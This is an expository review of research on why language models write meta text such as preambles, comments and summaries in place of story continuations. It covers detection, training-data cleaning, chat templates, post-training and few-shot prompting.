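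In the same study, researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to recognize degenerate passages using the *Typhoon* model's internal activations. When all of its clean examples were model-written, the probe classified 70 percent of Conrad's own prose as degenerate. Adding Conrad's paragraphs to the clean examples fixed this. A meta text detector trained only on typical model stories could make similar mistakes with an unusual human style, or with a model that imitates one well.

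### Predicting from the first step

Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, try to identify boilerplate replies before the model has written them, in order to save computation. They define boilerplate as replies that are interchangeable within their class, as one "You're welcome!" is with another. By this definition "Here is a continuation:" is also boilerplate, but "Why does he need the four words?" is not, because it is too tied to its prompt.

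The method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to every token in its vocabulary as the first token of its reply. The researchers recorded the logarithms of these probabilities for about 3,000 chats in four classes: harmful requests that a model should refuse, thanks, greetings, and ordinary conversation. A program classifies a new chat by finding the three recorded chats with the most similar log probabilities and using their classes. Accuracy was between 99.4 and 99.8 percent for five open models. It was 97.9 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 97.4 percent for GPT-4o, for which only the twenty most probable tokens are available.

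None of the classes is meta text, and the labels describe the user's message, not the model's reply. High accuracy therefore shows mainly that the first-step probabilities differ between kinds of message. There is some evidence that they also reflect the coming reply. When a system message told three small models not to give a recipe for Black Forest cake, the first-step probabilities for a request for that recipe moved towards those of the refusals.

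Some of the ordinary chats were missing information the model needed, such as "Describe the character of the protagonist in the given TV show" with no show given. Many of these ended up near the refusals, because the models were about to explain that they couldn't help without more information. A first-step classifier with these four classes would therefore probably label a puzzled question about a story as a refusal. Adding a class for meta text might help, though nobody has shown that it would separate cleanly from the others.

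Even the best possible classifier of this kind can't distinguish between outputs from the same prompt, because the first-step probabilities depend only on the prompt. In the Wordcraft infilling test, Meena's four printed outputs for one prompt without examples included two that were meta text. A classifier that uses only first-step probabilities must give all four the same label, so it's wrong about two of them. It either flags stories, such as the blinding flash of light, or misses meta text, such as the string of questions. It would also have trouble detecting closing notes, which may come a thousand tokens after the first step.

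The signal seems better suited to comparing prompts than to sorting outputs. A developer could measure how much probability the model gives to openings such as "Here" and "Sure" under two versions of a prompt, without generating any stories. This would give a rough estimate of the risk of a preamble, but little information about the other forms of meta text.

### From flags to a rate

When meta text is rare, even a good detector can give an inaccurate count. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 outputs contain meta text, and a judge catches 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 3 percent of clean outputs. The judge flags 18 of the 20 and about 29 of the 980 clean outputs, so the apparent rate is 4.7 percent instead of 2 percent, and most of the flags are wrong.

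If the two error rates are known, a short formula corrects the count. Let p be the true share of outputs with meta text, q the share that the judge flags, s the share of real cases it catches, and f the share of clean outputs it flags by mistake. Then:

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

and therefore

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

With the invented figures, (0.047 − 0.03) / (0.9 − 0.03) gives about 0.02, the true rate. To estimate s and f, someone has to label outputs by hand. A random sample of 200 would contain only about four cases of meta text, too few to estimate how often the judge misses it. Reading all the flagged outputs and a large sample of the unflagged ones is more efficient. The error rates also have to come from the same kind of text and prompt as the outputs being measured, since a judge that is reliable on third-person sea stories may fail on metafiction.

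The formula gives an average, and the uncertainty around it depends on whether the outputs are independent. Replies to separate prompts usually are, but passages in a long story that a model builds from its own output are not, because a stray comment becomes part of the text that the model continues. In the *Typhoon* experiments, the judge rated 82 percent of passages as clean when the preceding ten were all clean, and 28 percent when the preceding ten were all degenerate. One stray comment can therefore lead to many flagged passages in a row, so Wei and colleagues calculate the uncertainty of their failure rates from the differences between whole runs, not between passages.

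## Why models trained on web pages leave the story

Many stories on the web share a page with writing about them. An amateur novelist may open a chapter with an apology for the long wait and close it with a request for reviews, and readers then leave comments underneath. Training a base model on that page raises the probability of every token on it, including the tokens of the apology and the comments. When a prompt contains a story of this kind, an accurate prediction of the next text will therefore sometimes be a comment. (Chat models have further reasons to talk about a story, which come from post-training.)

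This explanation works only if notes and comments are common around stories, survive the cleaning that developers do before training, and are likely at the point where the writer's text stops. There is some evidence on each point, but almost none of it comes from studies of meta text.

### Notes and comments around stories

The fan fiction site Archive of Our Own hosted about 8 million works when researchers collected texts from it for *Trigger Warnings* (2022), a study on detecting violence in fan fiction. Each work comes with a rating, content warnings, a list of characters, the author's own tags, and comments and "kudos" from readers. For *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis* (2020), Bischoff, Deckers and colleagues collected 5.8 million stories from another site, fanfiction.net, to test whether software can recognize authors by their style. They removed author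 names, notes and disclaimers from the texts. Notes must have been common enough to be worth removing, but the paper doesn't give the share of stories that had them.

On r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum, one person posts a premise and others reply with stories. A reply can include the author's remarks as well as the story. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) introduced a widely used dataset built from three years of the forum. The paper lists posts by bots, deleted posts, announcements, moderators' comments and stories under 30 words as removed, but it doesn't list authors' remarks.

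Some of those remarks were still in the dataset years later. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven et al., 2025) used part of the dataset as a sample of human fiction, and had to filter out replies that started with remarks such as "This is my first post" or "Feedback welcome." The paper doesn't report how many replies it removed, and it mentions only remarks at the start, so requests for feedback at the end may have stayed in. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo et al., 2025) built a newer collection from the same forum to train automatic judges of fiction. It filtered stories by votes and length, and describes no step for removing writers' remarks.

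Fiction is also a small part of the web. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to sort a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats. Creative writing made up 1.9 percent, comment sections and discussion forums 8.3 percent, and user reviews another 1.9 percent. Each page was assigned only its most prominent format, so a story with thirty comments counts as either creative writing or a comment section, and the figures don't measure how often comments follow stories. Developers often apply a quality filter to a cleaned corpus, which changes these shares. One filter that favours educational pages would reduce creative writing to 1.3 percent and comment sections and forums to 4.4 percent, while another filter would raise them to 5.4 and 12.4 percent.

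Books contain long stretches of story without reader comments, but their share of openly documented training data has shrunk. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, puts the share at roughly 15 percent of a leading corpus in 2020, 4.5 percent of another in 2023 and 0.2 percent of a third in 2024. If the web-page explanation is right, this change should have made models more likely to leave the story, other things being equal.

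### What page cleaning removes

Developers rarely train on raw pages. A program first tries to extract the main text, which is often a small part of the page. For *Babbar26 main × genre* (Bournonville, Levy et al., 2026), annotators marked the main content of 1,111 web pages. It averaged 11,815 characters, about a fifth of the average page. The annotation guide excludes comments from the main content of an article, but annotators found this hard to apply. Agreement between two sets of annotations, corrected for chance, was lowest on article pages (a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, compared with 0.89 for pages built around something like a form or a media player). Bournonville and colleagues attribute this to the less obvious boundary between an article, its comments and related material, a boundary that extraction programs also have to find.

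Developers then apply rules to the remaining lines. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that menus, calls to action and social media counters were left in the text after extraction. Its filters discarded lines that were mostly capitals, single-word lines and counters such as "3 likes", and cut phrases like "Read more..." from short lines. According to Freeburg, the older C4 corpus kept only lines that ended with a punctuation mark such as a full stop.

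Rules like these depend on what a line looks like. "THE END" fails both because it is in capitals and has no full stop, but "Thanks for reading, and please tell me what you think of the ending." passes both. Such cleaning can therefore remove most of the website's own text but leave the author's remarks.

A language model can filter text by meaning instead. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) had GPT-4o mini label 328,472 lines from an already cleaned corpus, and about 14 percent were low-quality material such as advertising, navigation text and contact details. But they count forum posts as good text, so a reader's well-written comment on a story would probably pass the filter. They compared small models trained on filtered and unfiltered text using HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense that doesn't measure how well a model stays in a story.

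Cleaning for fiction can be more thorough. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) prepared 150 books by removing tables of contents, illustration captions and the notice that marks the end of a Project Gutenberg ebook. Fixed notices are easy to find with pattern matching, but authors' remarks are harder to find because their wording varies. No published study seems to have trained two models on the same stories, one with the surrounding notes and comments and one without, and counted how often each leaves the story.

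### In mid-scene and after an ending

Even if notes are common in the training data, they are much more likely at some points than at others. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 web pages, each with a 200-sentence story (all figures here are invented). On 400 of the pages, an author's note or a comment follows the story's last sentence, and the other 600 pages end there. On 20 of the 1,000 pages, the author also interrupts the story once with a note.

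Each story has 199 gaps between sentences, so there are 199,000 gaps in all, and 20 of them contain a note. A model that predicts these pages accurately will give a note a probability of about 0.0001 at a gap in the middle of a scene, and 0.4 after the last sentence. If a writer requests ten more sentences in the middle of a scene, and the story doesn't end within them, a note would interrupt the story about once in a thousand requests.

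The prompt often leaves it unclear whether the story has ended. If e is the probability that it has, then:

P(leaving the story) = e × 0.4 + (1 − e) × 0.0001

The chance that the model leaves the story depends almost entirely on how much the writer's last lines resemble an ending. When the man has just put one foot on the path, e is close to zero. If the last line is "He never walked that path again", e might be 0.25, and the chance of leaving the story rises to about 10 percent.

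How often a model leaves the story also depends on whether it can stop. On 600 of the pages, the story's last sentence is followed by the token that marks the end of the text. If the software blocks that token to get a longer output, the total probability of notes and comments rises from 0.4 to 1.

*AI Fan Fiction*, an August 2020 blog post on arr.am, describes much the same pattern. The blogger wrote stories with GPT-3, which was a base model at the time, using a script that offered twelve continuations at each step and added the chosen one to the prompt. At the end of a story, GPT-3 often produced blank lines, "The End", or "non-story text like reviews or comments". The reviews and comments are meta text, though "The End" is arguably the last line of the story.

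The post gives no counts, and the blogger had more chances to notice a stray review near the endings. Steering a story towards a resolution took 60 to 120 suggestions per decision, so the blogger saw far more outputs there than elsewhere. The prompt may have contributed too. The printed story starts from the line "Here's a short story by Terry Pratchett", which sounds like the introduction to a story on a web page, and that page might well have comments.

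*CollabStory* (2024), in which several models took turns writing parts of a story, found a milder version of this problem. Llama added "The end" when it wrote the closing part, and the researchers later deleted the phrase.

There is less evidence about the middle of a story. Freeburg deleted every chapter title and other heading from the prose he gave base models, and the models almost never added one. This suggests that a model given uninterrupted prose tends to continue without interruption, but the result only indirectly supports the low figure in the example, because a heading isn't a comment.

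Ebooks can contain extra text before and after the story. *Towards a science of human stories* (2017) used filters that cut text from the beginning and end of 98.9 percent of the Project Gutenberg books in its sample. On average, they removed less than 1 percent of the lines at the beginning and 3 to 4 percent at the end. The filters targeted only front and back matter, so these figures don't measure how often something interrupts the story itself.

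### Base models that needed an opening

A writer who starts from a premise has a different problem, because the prompt may not yet look like part of a story. Peeperkorn and colleagues encountered this problem in their study, which measured how varied the stories of base and chat models are and did not measure meta text.

The study selected prompts with at least 50 human replies from the WritingPrompts dataset and removed offensive ones. It then filtered out replies that opened with commentary and kept the first 50 remaining replies to each prompt, leaving 53 prompts and 2,650 human stories. It compared the base and chat versions of five model families: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B.

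The base models received the label "Writing prompt:", the premise, and the words "The story is as follows:". Given only this, they often produced repetitive or broken text, or something that wasn't a story, so the researchers added the first 20 tokens of a human story, perhaps fifteen words, for the models to continue. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the chat models the same openings, once in this plain format and once inside a chat template with the instruction "Write a story".

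For each premise and format, each model wrote 50 outputs of up to 500 tokens, one from each human opening, using a top-p of 0.95 and a temperature of 1. The chat versions' stories were less varied than the base versions' in all five families (p < 0.001). In the two OLMo families, most of the loss of variety came from direct preference optimization, a post-training stage that uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

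The need for an opening fits the web-page explanation. A page that starts with "Writing prompt:" could be a list of prompts or a lesson plan, and a few words of narration make both less likely. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of these pages lead into a story, and that a given opening is 50 times as likely on those pages as on the rest. Adding the opening to the prompt then cuts the chance that the page doesn't lead into a story from 50 percent to about 2 percent. The same reasoning may explain why the LaMDA version without dialog training could respond to a rewriting request with "Here are more writing tips and tricks." A page that contains such a request may well be a page of writing advice.

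But the study can't confirm this. Peeperkorn and colleagues don't say how many outputs failed without an opening, or how many of those failures were meta text. Repetition is a common weakness of small base models and has nothing to do with comments on web pages. The test conditions also made meta text less likely. The openings came from replies without introductory remarks, and many outputs would have hit the 500-token limit before reaching an ending. (The human stories in the test set of Fein and colleagues average 550 words, which is more than 500 tokens.)

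### Labels for the source of a text

If base models leave the story because they can't identify the kind of page they are continuing, labeling each page with its source might help. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address in front of its text for the first 90 percent of training, then left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average benchmark score of a standard model trained on 50 percent more text.

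The addresses also gave users some control over the output. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address made toxic text less likely, and a made-up address, factquizmaster.com, improved answers to common-knowledge questions. Similarly, the address of a site that publishes novels might help a model continue the story. The address of a fan fiction site could make the model more likely to write about the story instead, since author's notes are a normal part of its pages. Gao and colleagues measured benchmark performance and toxicity, so there is no direct evidence for either guess.

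*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that only web addresses made training faster, while labels for topic, format or quality made no noticeable difference. This result is about training speed, so a label such as "creative writing" might still help steer a finished model.

Training with labels may even make a model work less well for writers who leave them out. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial languages, models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, but about as good with longer prompts. If the same holds for English, a model trained with labels could be more likely to misjudge a single sentence about an elderly man on a dark path. A web address used as a label also applies to the whole page, so it doesn't show where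 the story stops and the comments begin.

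## Why chat models answer a story instead of continuing it

In Lambert's example, a base model asked for the capital of France might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because documents often contain lists of questions. After developers fine-tune the model on instructions and replies, it answers that the capital is Paris.

Almost everyone wants that change for questions, but it causes trouble with stories, because a chat model has learned to treat the user's words as a message and its own words as the reply. A passage of fiction with no request is an odd message, and a comment, a summary or a question is a natural reply. Comments on web pages mostly come after the end of a story, but a reply can come after any sentence, even in the middle of a scene.

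### One sentence in two formats

A chat model receives the sentence about the elderly man inside a chat template, while a base model receives only the bare text. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the template for Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google. The template labels the user's turn "user" and then puts the label "model" where the reply begins.

The base and chat versions of Gemma 4 also stop differently. The base version has learned to produce an end-of-text token where a document ends, and the chat version has learned to produce an end-of-turn marker where a message ends. A reply such as "I don't understand, could you explain?" is a normal message but would be a strange document.

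The markers get their meaning from training. According to the tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), developers can train a model on text in which "User:" comes before each question and "Model:" before each answer. When the model later sees the two labels, it treats the text between them as a question and continues with what looks like a response. The AI developer Anthropic describes assistants as language models that complete one side of a dialogue, and suggests thinking of the assistant as a character that the model simulates.

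Developers build chat models this way, but the claim that the character would comment on a story is an inference from what a helpful person might do with a page of fiction and no instructions. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers some indirect support. The researchers found a direction in the internal activations of two chat models that corresponds to the assistant character, and pushed the base versions of those models along it. The base models' descriptions of themselves shifted towards helpful kinds of people. The assistant character therefore seems to build on human helpers in the documents the model was trained on. But the experiment used sentences about the model itself, not stories.

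### The AI Brown and AI Koditex corpora

More direct evidence comes from *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), for which the linguists Milička, Marklová and Cvrček needed chat models to continue texts. They were building two collections of model-written text to compare with human writing. They started from 500 English texts in BE21, a collection of recent British writing in many genres, and 676 Czech texts from a similar collection called Koditex. They gave the model the first 500 words of each text, counting punctuation marks as words, and kept the rest, about 1,500 words in English, to compare with the model's continuation.

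They used 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, released between 2023 and early 2025, mostly at temperatures of 0 and 1. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) report in a companion study, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, that the base models received only the passage and continued it. Without a request to continue, the chat models tended to analyse the passage, summarize it or answer questions about it. According to the companion study, the chat models also evaluated or rated it.

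Comments on web pages can't easily explain this behaviour, because the passages were the openings of longer texts and few would have looked finished. Turn-taking explains it, but the evidence is only a general observation. Milička and colleagues don't say how many passages they tried without a request or how often each model failed to continue. They also don't report fiction separately, and a model may well be more likely to summarise a news article than a short story.

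For the actual corpora, they gave the chat models a system message that began "Please continue the text in the same manner and style". In it, they asked for at least five thousand words and allowed factual errors. Nearly every model then produced at least partly coherent continuations in English, but the chat models "frequently" started with a preamble such as "Certainly! Here is a continuation in a similar style:". The article gives no count of these either. The researchers removed preambles from the cleaned texts but kept them in the raw files, so anyone can still count them by downloading those files.

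Something similar happens when models rewrite text. *InSerter* (2025), a study of speech models, used a GPT model to rewrite instructions with the disfluencies of spoken language. The model sometimes responded to the instructions instead, unless the prompt explicitly told it not to.

### The request before or after the passage

To imitate ChatGPT in one part of each corpus, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo a long system prompt copied from a leaked ChatGPT prompt. That prompt doesn't ask for a continuation, so they tried adding a short request either before or after each passage. Placing it before the passage was ineffective. The resulting corpus was about half the intended size, and the model often refused. Placing it after the passage worked better, so they used that position.

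Turn-taking may explain this. The reply directly follows a request placed at the end of the user's message. If the request comes at the start, 500 words of someone else's text separate it from the reply, and the model may respond to that text instead.

But order can't be the whole explanation, because in the main runs the request was in the system message, which also comes before the passage, and GPT-3.5-turbo refused at most 0.4 percent of the English texts. The model may follow a request in the system message more closely than one in the user's message, or the long ChatGPT prompt may have made the request less effective. The researchers give no exact figures for the position that failed, and they tested it with only one system prompt, so the finding may not hold for other models. Still, a writer loses nothing by moving a request to the end.

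The long prompt also affected the style of the continuations. In the companion study, Milička and colleagues scored each English text on six dimensions, such as how narrative it is. With the long prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo's scores were closer to those of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o than to its own scores with the plain request.

### Why refusals are not a measure of meta text

Milička and colleagues do count refusals. These are some of the rates at temperature 1:

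| Model and input | English | Czech |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, plain request to continue | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, long ChatGPT prompt | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| davinci-002 (base), passage only | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (base), passage only | 1.6% | No usable texts |

In English, about 35 of 500 texts resulted in refusals with the long prompt, and none did with the plain request. That gap is too large to be chance, but it can't be attributed to the long prompt alone because the position of the request also differed.

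The refusal rates are a poor measure of how common meta text was. An output with a preamble and three thousand words of continuation contains meta text but isn't a refusal, and the same is true of a summary of the passage. Some of the refusals were apologies based on content policy, which are better counted separately from meta text. The true rate of meta text under the long prompt could therefore be well above or below 7 percent.

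GPT-4's refusal rate was zero in both languages, but it may still have sometimes addressed the user instead of continuing the text. Its most frequent four-word sequence in Czech, which occurred 431 times, means "is your opinion on". Some of these occurrences may be questions to the user about the passage, while others may be part of interviews that GPT-4 was correctly continuing. Telling them apart would require reading the outputs.

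The refusal figures may include other kinds of failed output, since the article doesn't explain how the researchers identified refusals. The base model davinci-002 has a refusal rate of 0.7 percent in Czech, or about five texts, although it had no chat training that would teach it to refuse. Much of its Czech output was nonsense.

### Changing the format of the same model

Base and chat models differ in both weights and input format, so comparing them doesn't show how much the format matters. One model in the corpora helps a little to separate the two. OpenAI offered a post-trained version of GPT-3.5-turbo that accepted plain text without a chat template. Milička and colleagues gave it only the passages, as they did with the base models, and it refused just 0.4 percent of the English ones. Post-training evidently doesn't force a model to treat every text as a message, but this version may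 also have been trained differently from the chat version.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five chat models the same tasks with and without the chat template, keeping the weights fixed. They measured how much ten responses to the same prompt differed in meaning. In three of the tasks, the models completed stories from 512 prompts per task. All five models gave less varied responses with the template on all three. On one set of short stories, Llama 3 8B scored 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it, on a scale where 0 means that all responses have the same meaning.

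The effect did not require special markers. Responses became more varied when Yun and colleagues replaced the full template with the plain words "user" and "assistant", but they were still less varied than with the instruction alone. The template also made the first few tokens of a response, where a preamble would appear, more predictable.

These results show that the format alone can trigger habits from post-training, but the study measured only variety, so it doesn't show whether writing about the story is one of those habits. Some of the extra variety without a template could come from outputs that weren't stories.

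### How post-training could reward a preamble

A chat model may write "Certainly!" before a story because it learned the habit from the example replies that developers use for fine-tuning. If 20 percent of the example replies to writing requests start with a courtesy, a model that learns them accurately will start with one about 20 percent of the time. Turn-taking doesn't explain the habit, because a reply could consist entirely of story text.

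Preference ratings could then strengthen the habit. In this stage of post-training, raters compare pairs of replies, and developers use their choices to give every reply y a score r(y). They then train the model towards higher scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its earlier behaviour. In the standard theory, the ideal result is:

P_new(y | s) is proportional to P_old(y | s) × e^(r(y)/β)

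Suppose two replies contain the same story, one has a preamble, and raters choose that one 55 percent of the time. The usual model of such choices gives it a score advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With β at 0.1, the odds of a preamble increase by a factor of about 7.4, and its probability rises from 20 to 65 percent. If raters choose the reply with the preamble only 45 percent of the time, the probability falls to about 3 percent. (All of these figures are invented.)

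So a slight preference among raters can have a large effect in either direction. Raters who read replies in a chat window might like a polite opening that would annoy someone working in a story editor. This is a guess, and no one seems to have published measurements of how raters judge preambles before fiction.

Chat models may also get the habit from other models' text, which developers often use to train them. Milička and colleagues suggest this explanation for another stock phrase, "testament to", which occurs 222 times per million words in the English corpus and 7 times in the human texts. The phrase appears mainly in text from chat models, including ones from different companies. "Certainly! Here is a continuation" could have spread the same way.

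### Base models trained on chats

Many newer base models are trained on conversations before post-training begins. According to *Trinity Large*, Arcee AI's article about its own models, most "base" releases include some instruction data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that a growing number of mainstream models are trained on such data during mid-training, a stage between general text prediction and post-training.

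The trend isn't universal. In the talk *The Base Model is Dead*, Singh (2026), head of pretraining at Arcee AI, points to conversational examples in the early training data of one recent model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, but describes another, MAI-Thinking-1, as trained without any text written by language models.

Developers have a good reason to include this material, because it can improve a model's benchmark scores. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open models, reports that adding instructions and reasoning examples raised a base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 with the same total amount of training text.

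There is evidence that some of these models reply to bare text. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 mathematics questions with no template and had GPT-4o mini judge whether each output answered the question or continued the text. The three Qwen2.5 models answered every time, while DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the question appeared in a conversation between a user and an assistant.

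Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen2.5 developers trained on questions joined directly to their answers. The developers report using question-and-answer data from chat models in the mathematical versions, but the exact format is a hypothesis. The result may not apply to fiction, because a solution normally follows a mathematics question in both textbooks and chats, whereas a paragraph of a story normally leads to another paragraph.

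The format of the added conversations matters too. When the Olmo 3 team trained a base model on conversations with special chat markers, the model began to write those markers in its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.02. The team finally removed the chat template and separated instructions from replies with line breaks. A base model trained this way might occasionally treat the end of a story paragraph as the end of an instruction, though nobody appears to have tested this.

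The 1.6 percent refusal rate of Llama 3.1 405B might be another effect of chat data. In the companion study, Milička and colleagues call davinci-002 a relatively "clean" base model and note that newer ones, including Llama, may have been trained on the output of other models. But 1.6 percent is only eight texts, and davinci-002's rate in Czech shows that such small counts are unreliable.

Arcee AI has released TrueBase, a checkpoint trained on 10 trillion tokens with no instruction data, for researchers who want to study a model of this kind. Comparing it with the company's regular base model on story passages would be informative but not conclusive, because the regular model was also trained on 7 trillion more tokens. Comparing the two Olmo 3 training runs, one with instructions and reasoning examples and one without, would be fairer.

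### Chat models in 2026

The newest model in the AI Brown corpus is GPT-4.5, from February 2025. Later chat models seem better at leaving out preambles when the prompt asks for the text alone. In Nakajima and Mizuno's 2026 study of rewritten abstracts, 19 of 23 model versions never triggered the program that removed conversational text. Models have also improved at following instructions in general. The largest Gemma 4 model scored 76.0 on IFBench, a test with automatically checkable instructions, while Gemma 3 27B scored 32.0, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*.

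Both results depend on explicit instructions, which a bare passage lacks. A model that has become better at guessing what users want might continue the story or give more detailed feedback on it. There seems to be no published count of how often current chat models do each.

Many current models can also write out their reasoning before they reply. Gemma 4 puts this reasoning between markers, so software can separate it from the reply. A model could put remarks about the task there instead of in the story, but it is also an open question whether this makes preambles less common.

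## How few-shot examples suppress meta text

A story alone doesn't show whether the text that follows should continue it or comment on it. Worked examples can help make this clear, as they seem to have done for infilling in Wordcraft. The two main explanations for such effects are that the examples give the model evidence about the kind of document it is continuing, and that they give it a pattern to copy.

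### Examples as evidence

Suppose that only two kinds of document could contain a given prompt. In a document of type W, the requested text follows every input. In a document of type D, a discussion of the input follows instead. If E₁, …, Eₙ are the examples in the prompt, Bayes' rule gives:

P(W | E₁, …, Eₙ) / P(D | E₁, …, Eₙ) = [P(W) / P(D)] × [P(E₁ | W) / P(E₁ | D)] × … × [P(Eₙ | W) / P(Eₙ | D)]

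The left side is the odds of "write the text" against "discuss the text" after the examples, and the first factor on the right is the same odds before them. Each remaining factor is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable one example is in the two types of document. If a model predicts both types of document accurately, its probabilities will follow the formula even if it doesn't carry out the calculation explicitly.

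In a hypothetical case, W and D start out equally likely, and each example is three times as probable in W as in D. The chance of meta text falls from 50 percent to 25 percent after one example, 10 percent after two and 3.6 percent after three. After four, the odds are 81 to 1 in favour of W, which leaves a chance of about 1.2 percent. The result also depends on the starting odds. If a chat model began at nine to one in favour of discussion, the same four examples would leave a 10 percent chance of meta text.

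These figures assume that the examples are independent once the type of document is known, but they aren't, because one person usually writes all of them in the same format. After a model has read one short answer in lower case, another is less surprising in either type of document, so it provides less evidence about which type it is. If the four ratios were 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2, their product would be 10.8 instead of 81, and the chance of meta text would be 8.5 percent, about seven times as high.

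Examples can't rule out documents that look exactly like W until they switch to discussion, such as a textbook that shows several solved exercises and then discusses the next one. Before the switch, every likelihood ratio between such a document and W is 1. Suppose these documents start with a probability of 1 percent, W with 50 percent and D with 49 percent. If each example favors W over D by a ratio of 3, four examples leave about 3 percent meta text, and no number of examples can bring it below about 2 percent.

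### A proof under simplified conditions

The evidence account has a mathematical version. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, assume that every training document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual layout of a short biography, which determines what tends to follow what. A model that predicts these documents perfectly averages over all the concepts that could explain its prompt:

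p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Call the concept behind the examples θ\* and any other concept θ. Apart from their starting probabilities, the weight of θ relative to θ\* after n examples is exp(n × rₙ(θ)), where

rₙ(θ) = (1/n) × log [p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ\*)]

If rₙ settles at a negative number, the weight of the wrong concept shrinks exponentially. In the invented case with a constant ratio of 3, r is −ln 3, or about −1.1, and the weight after four examples is 1/81, as before.

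The difficulty is that a few-shot prompt doesn't look like a training document. One of the prompts in the paper reads "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was". A biography would go on from Einstein's nationality to his occupation, not to Gandhi. Each join between examples is therefore improbable under every concept and adds an error. Xie and colleagues prove that the model still arrives at the best prediction, given enough examples, if

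KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε_start + ε_delim

Here k is the number of tokens in an example. Each KL term measures how much the predictions of θ and θ\* differ at one token, and the two ε terms are the errors from the joins. A longer example adds terms only on the left, so according to the theory, longer examples should work better. The theory also implies that the inputs, not just the answers, help to identify the task.

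The team tested this by training small models on an artificial language with five concepts. Accuracy rose as the number of examples increased from 0 to 64 and as their length increased from 3 to 10 tokens. Examples made no difference when the training data had only one concept, and the models failed when the prompts came from concepts missing from the training data. If real models behave similarly, examples of infilling work because the training data already contains something like fill-in-the-blank exercises.

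The odds formula multiplies likelihood ratios, which gives the same answer in any order, but reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percent. *AutoElicit* (2024) also cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property. For a list whose order carries no information, this property requires that a forecast doesn't drift, on average, when the forecaster extends the list with its own samples. The formula is therefore best used as a guide to what helps, not to calculate a real model's rate of meta text.

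Later theorists have kept the Bayesian idea but changed the assumptions. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes one analysis that limits the error to at most log(N)/τ, where N is the number of possible tasks and τ is the length of the prompt. Doubling the prompt's length halves this limit, and doubling the number of tasks raises it only slightly.

### Examples as a pattern to copy

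The rival account is based on attention heads, components of the model that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some of them, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) writes this rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B] and argues that induction heads play a major role in learning from a prompt.

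Suppose each answer in an infilling prompt follows the label "Missing words:". When the label appears for the last time, an induction head can attend to the tokens that followed it earlier, which all began a piece of story rather than a phrase like "Here is" or "What's". This makes meta text less likely, even if the model infers nothing about the type of document. It would also explain the long-lost son in one of Meena's infills, since a son appears in the examples.

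Exact copying can't produce a new answer, so this explanation only works if induction heads can match patterns more loosely. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) found some evidence for this in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. In one of their tasks, a fruit followed by an animal has the label "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession has the label "Bar". The examples never reused words from the question. Llama 3 8B got 99.4 percent right with ten examples. Disabling the 3 percent of heads with the strongest induction behaviour reduced this to 69.4 percent, while disabling the same number of random heads reduced it only to 98.3 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. On ordinary language tasks, disabling induction heads removed most of the benefit of having examples.

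Other experiments suggest that the model also forms a summary of the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the model GPT-J worked examples of simple tasks, such as finding the opposite of a word. They averaged the output of each of ten attention heads over many such prompts and added the averages together to make what they call a function vector. They then inserted this vector into the model's computation on prompts with no examples. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent on questions that GPT-J could answer when given ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked within an ordinary sentence, where there was no list of pairs to copy.

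*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in twelve models with up to 7 billion parameters. Some heads take part in both mechanisms, and the earlier experiments had not separated them. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while keeping the main function-vector heads hurt performance about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads did much more damage, especially in larger models. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads during training, so copying may be a step towards the more abstract mechanism.

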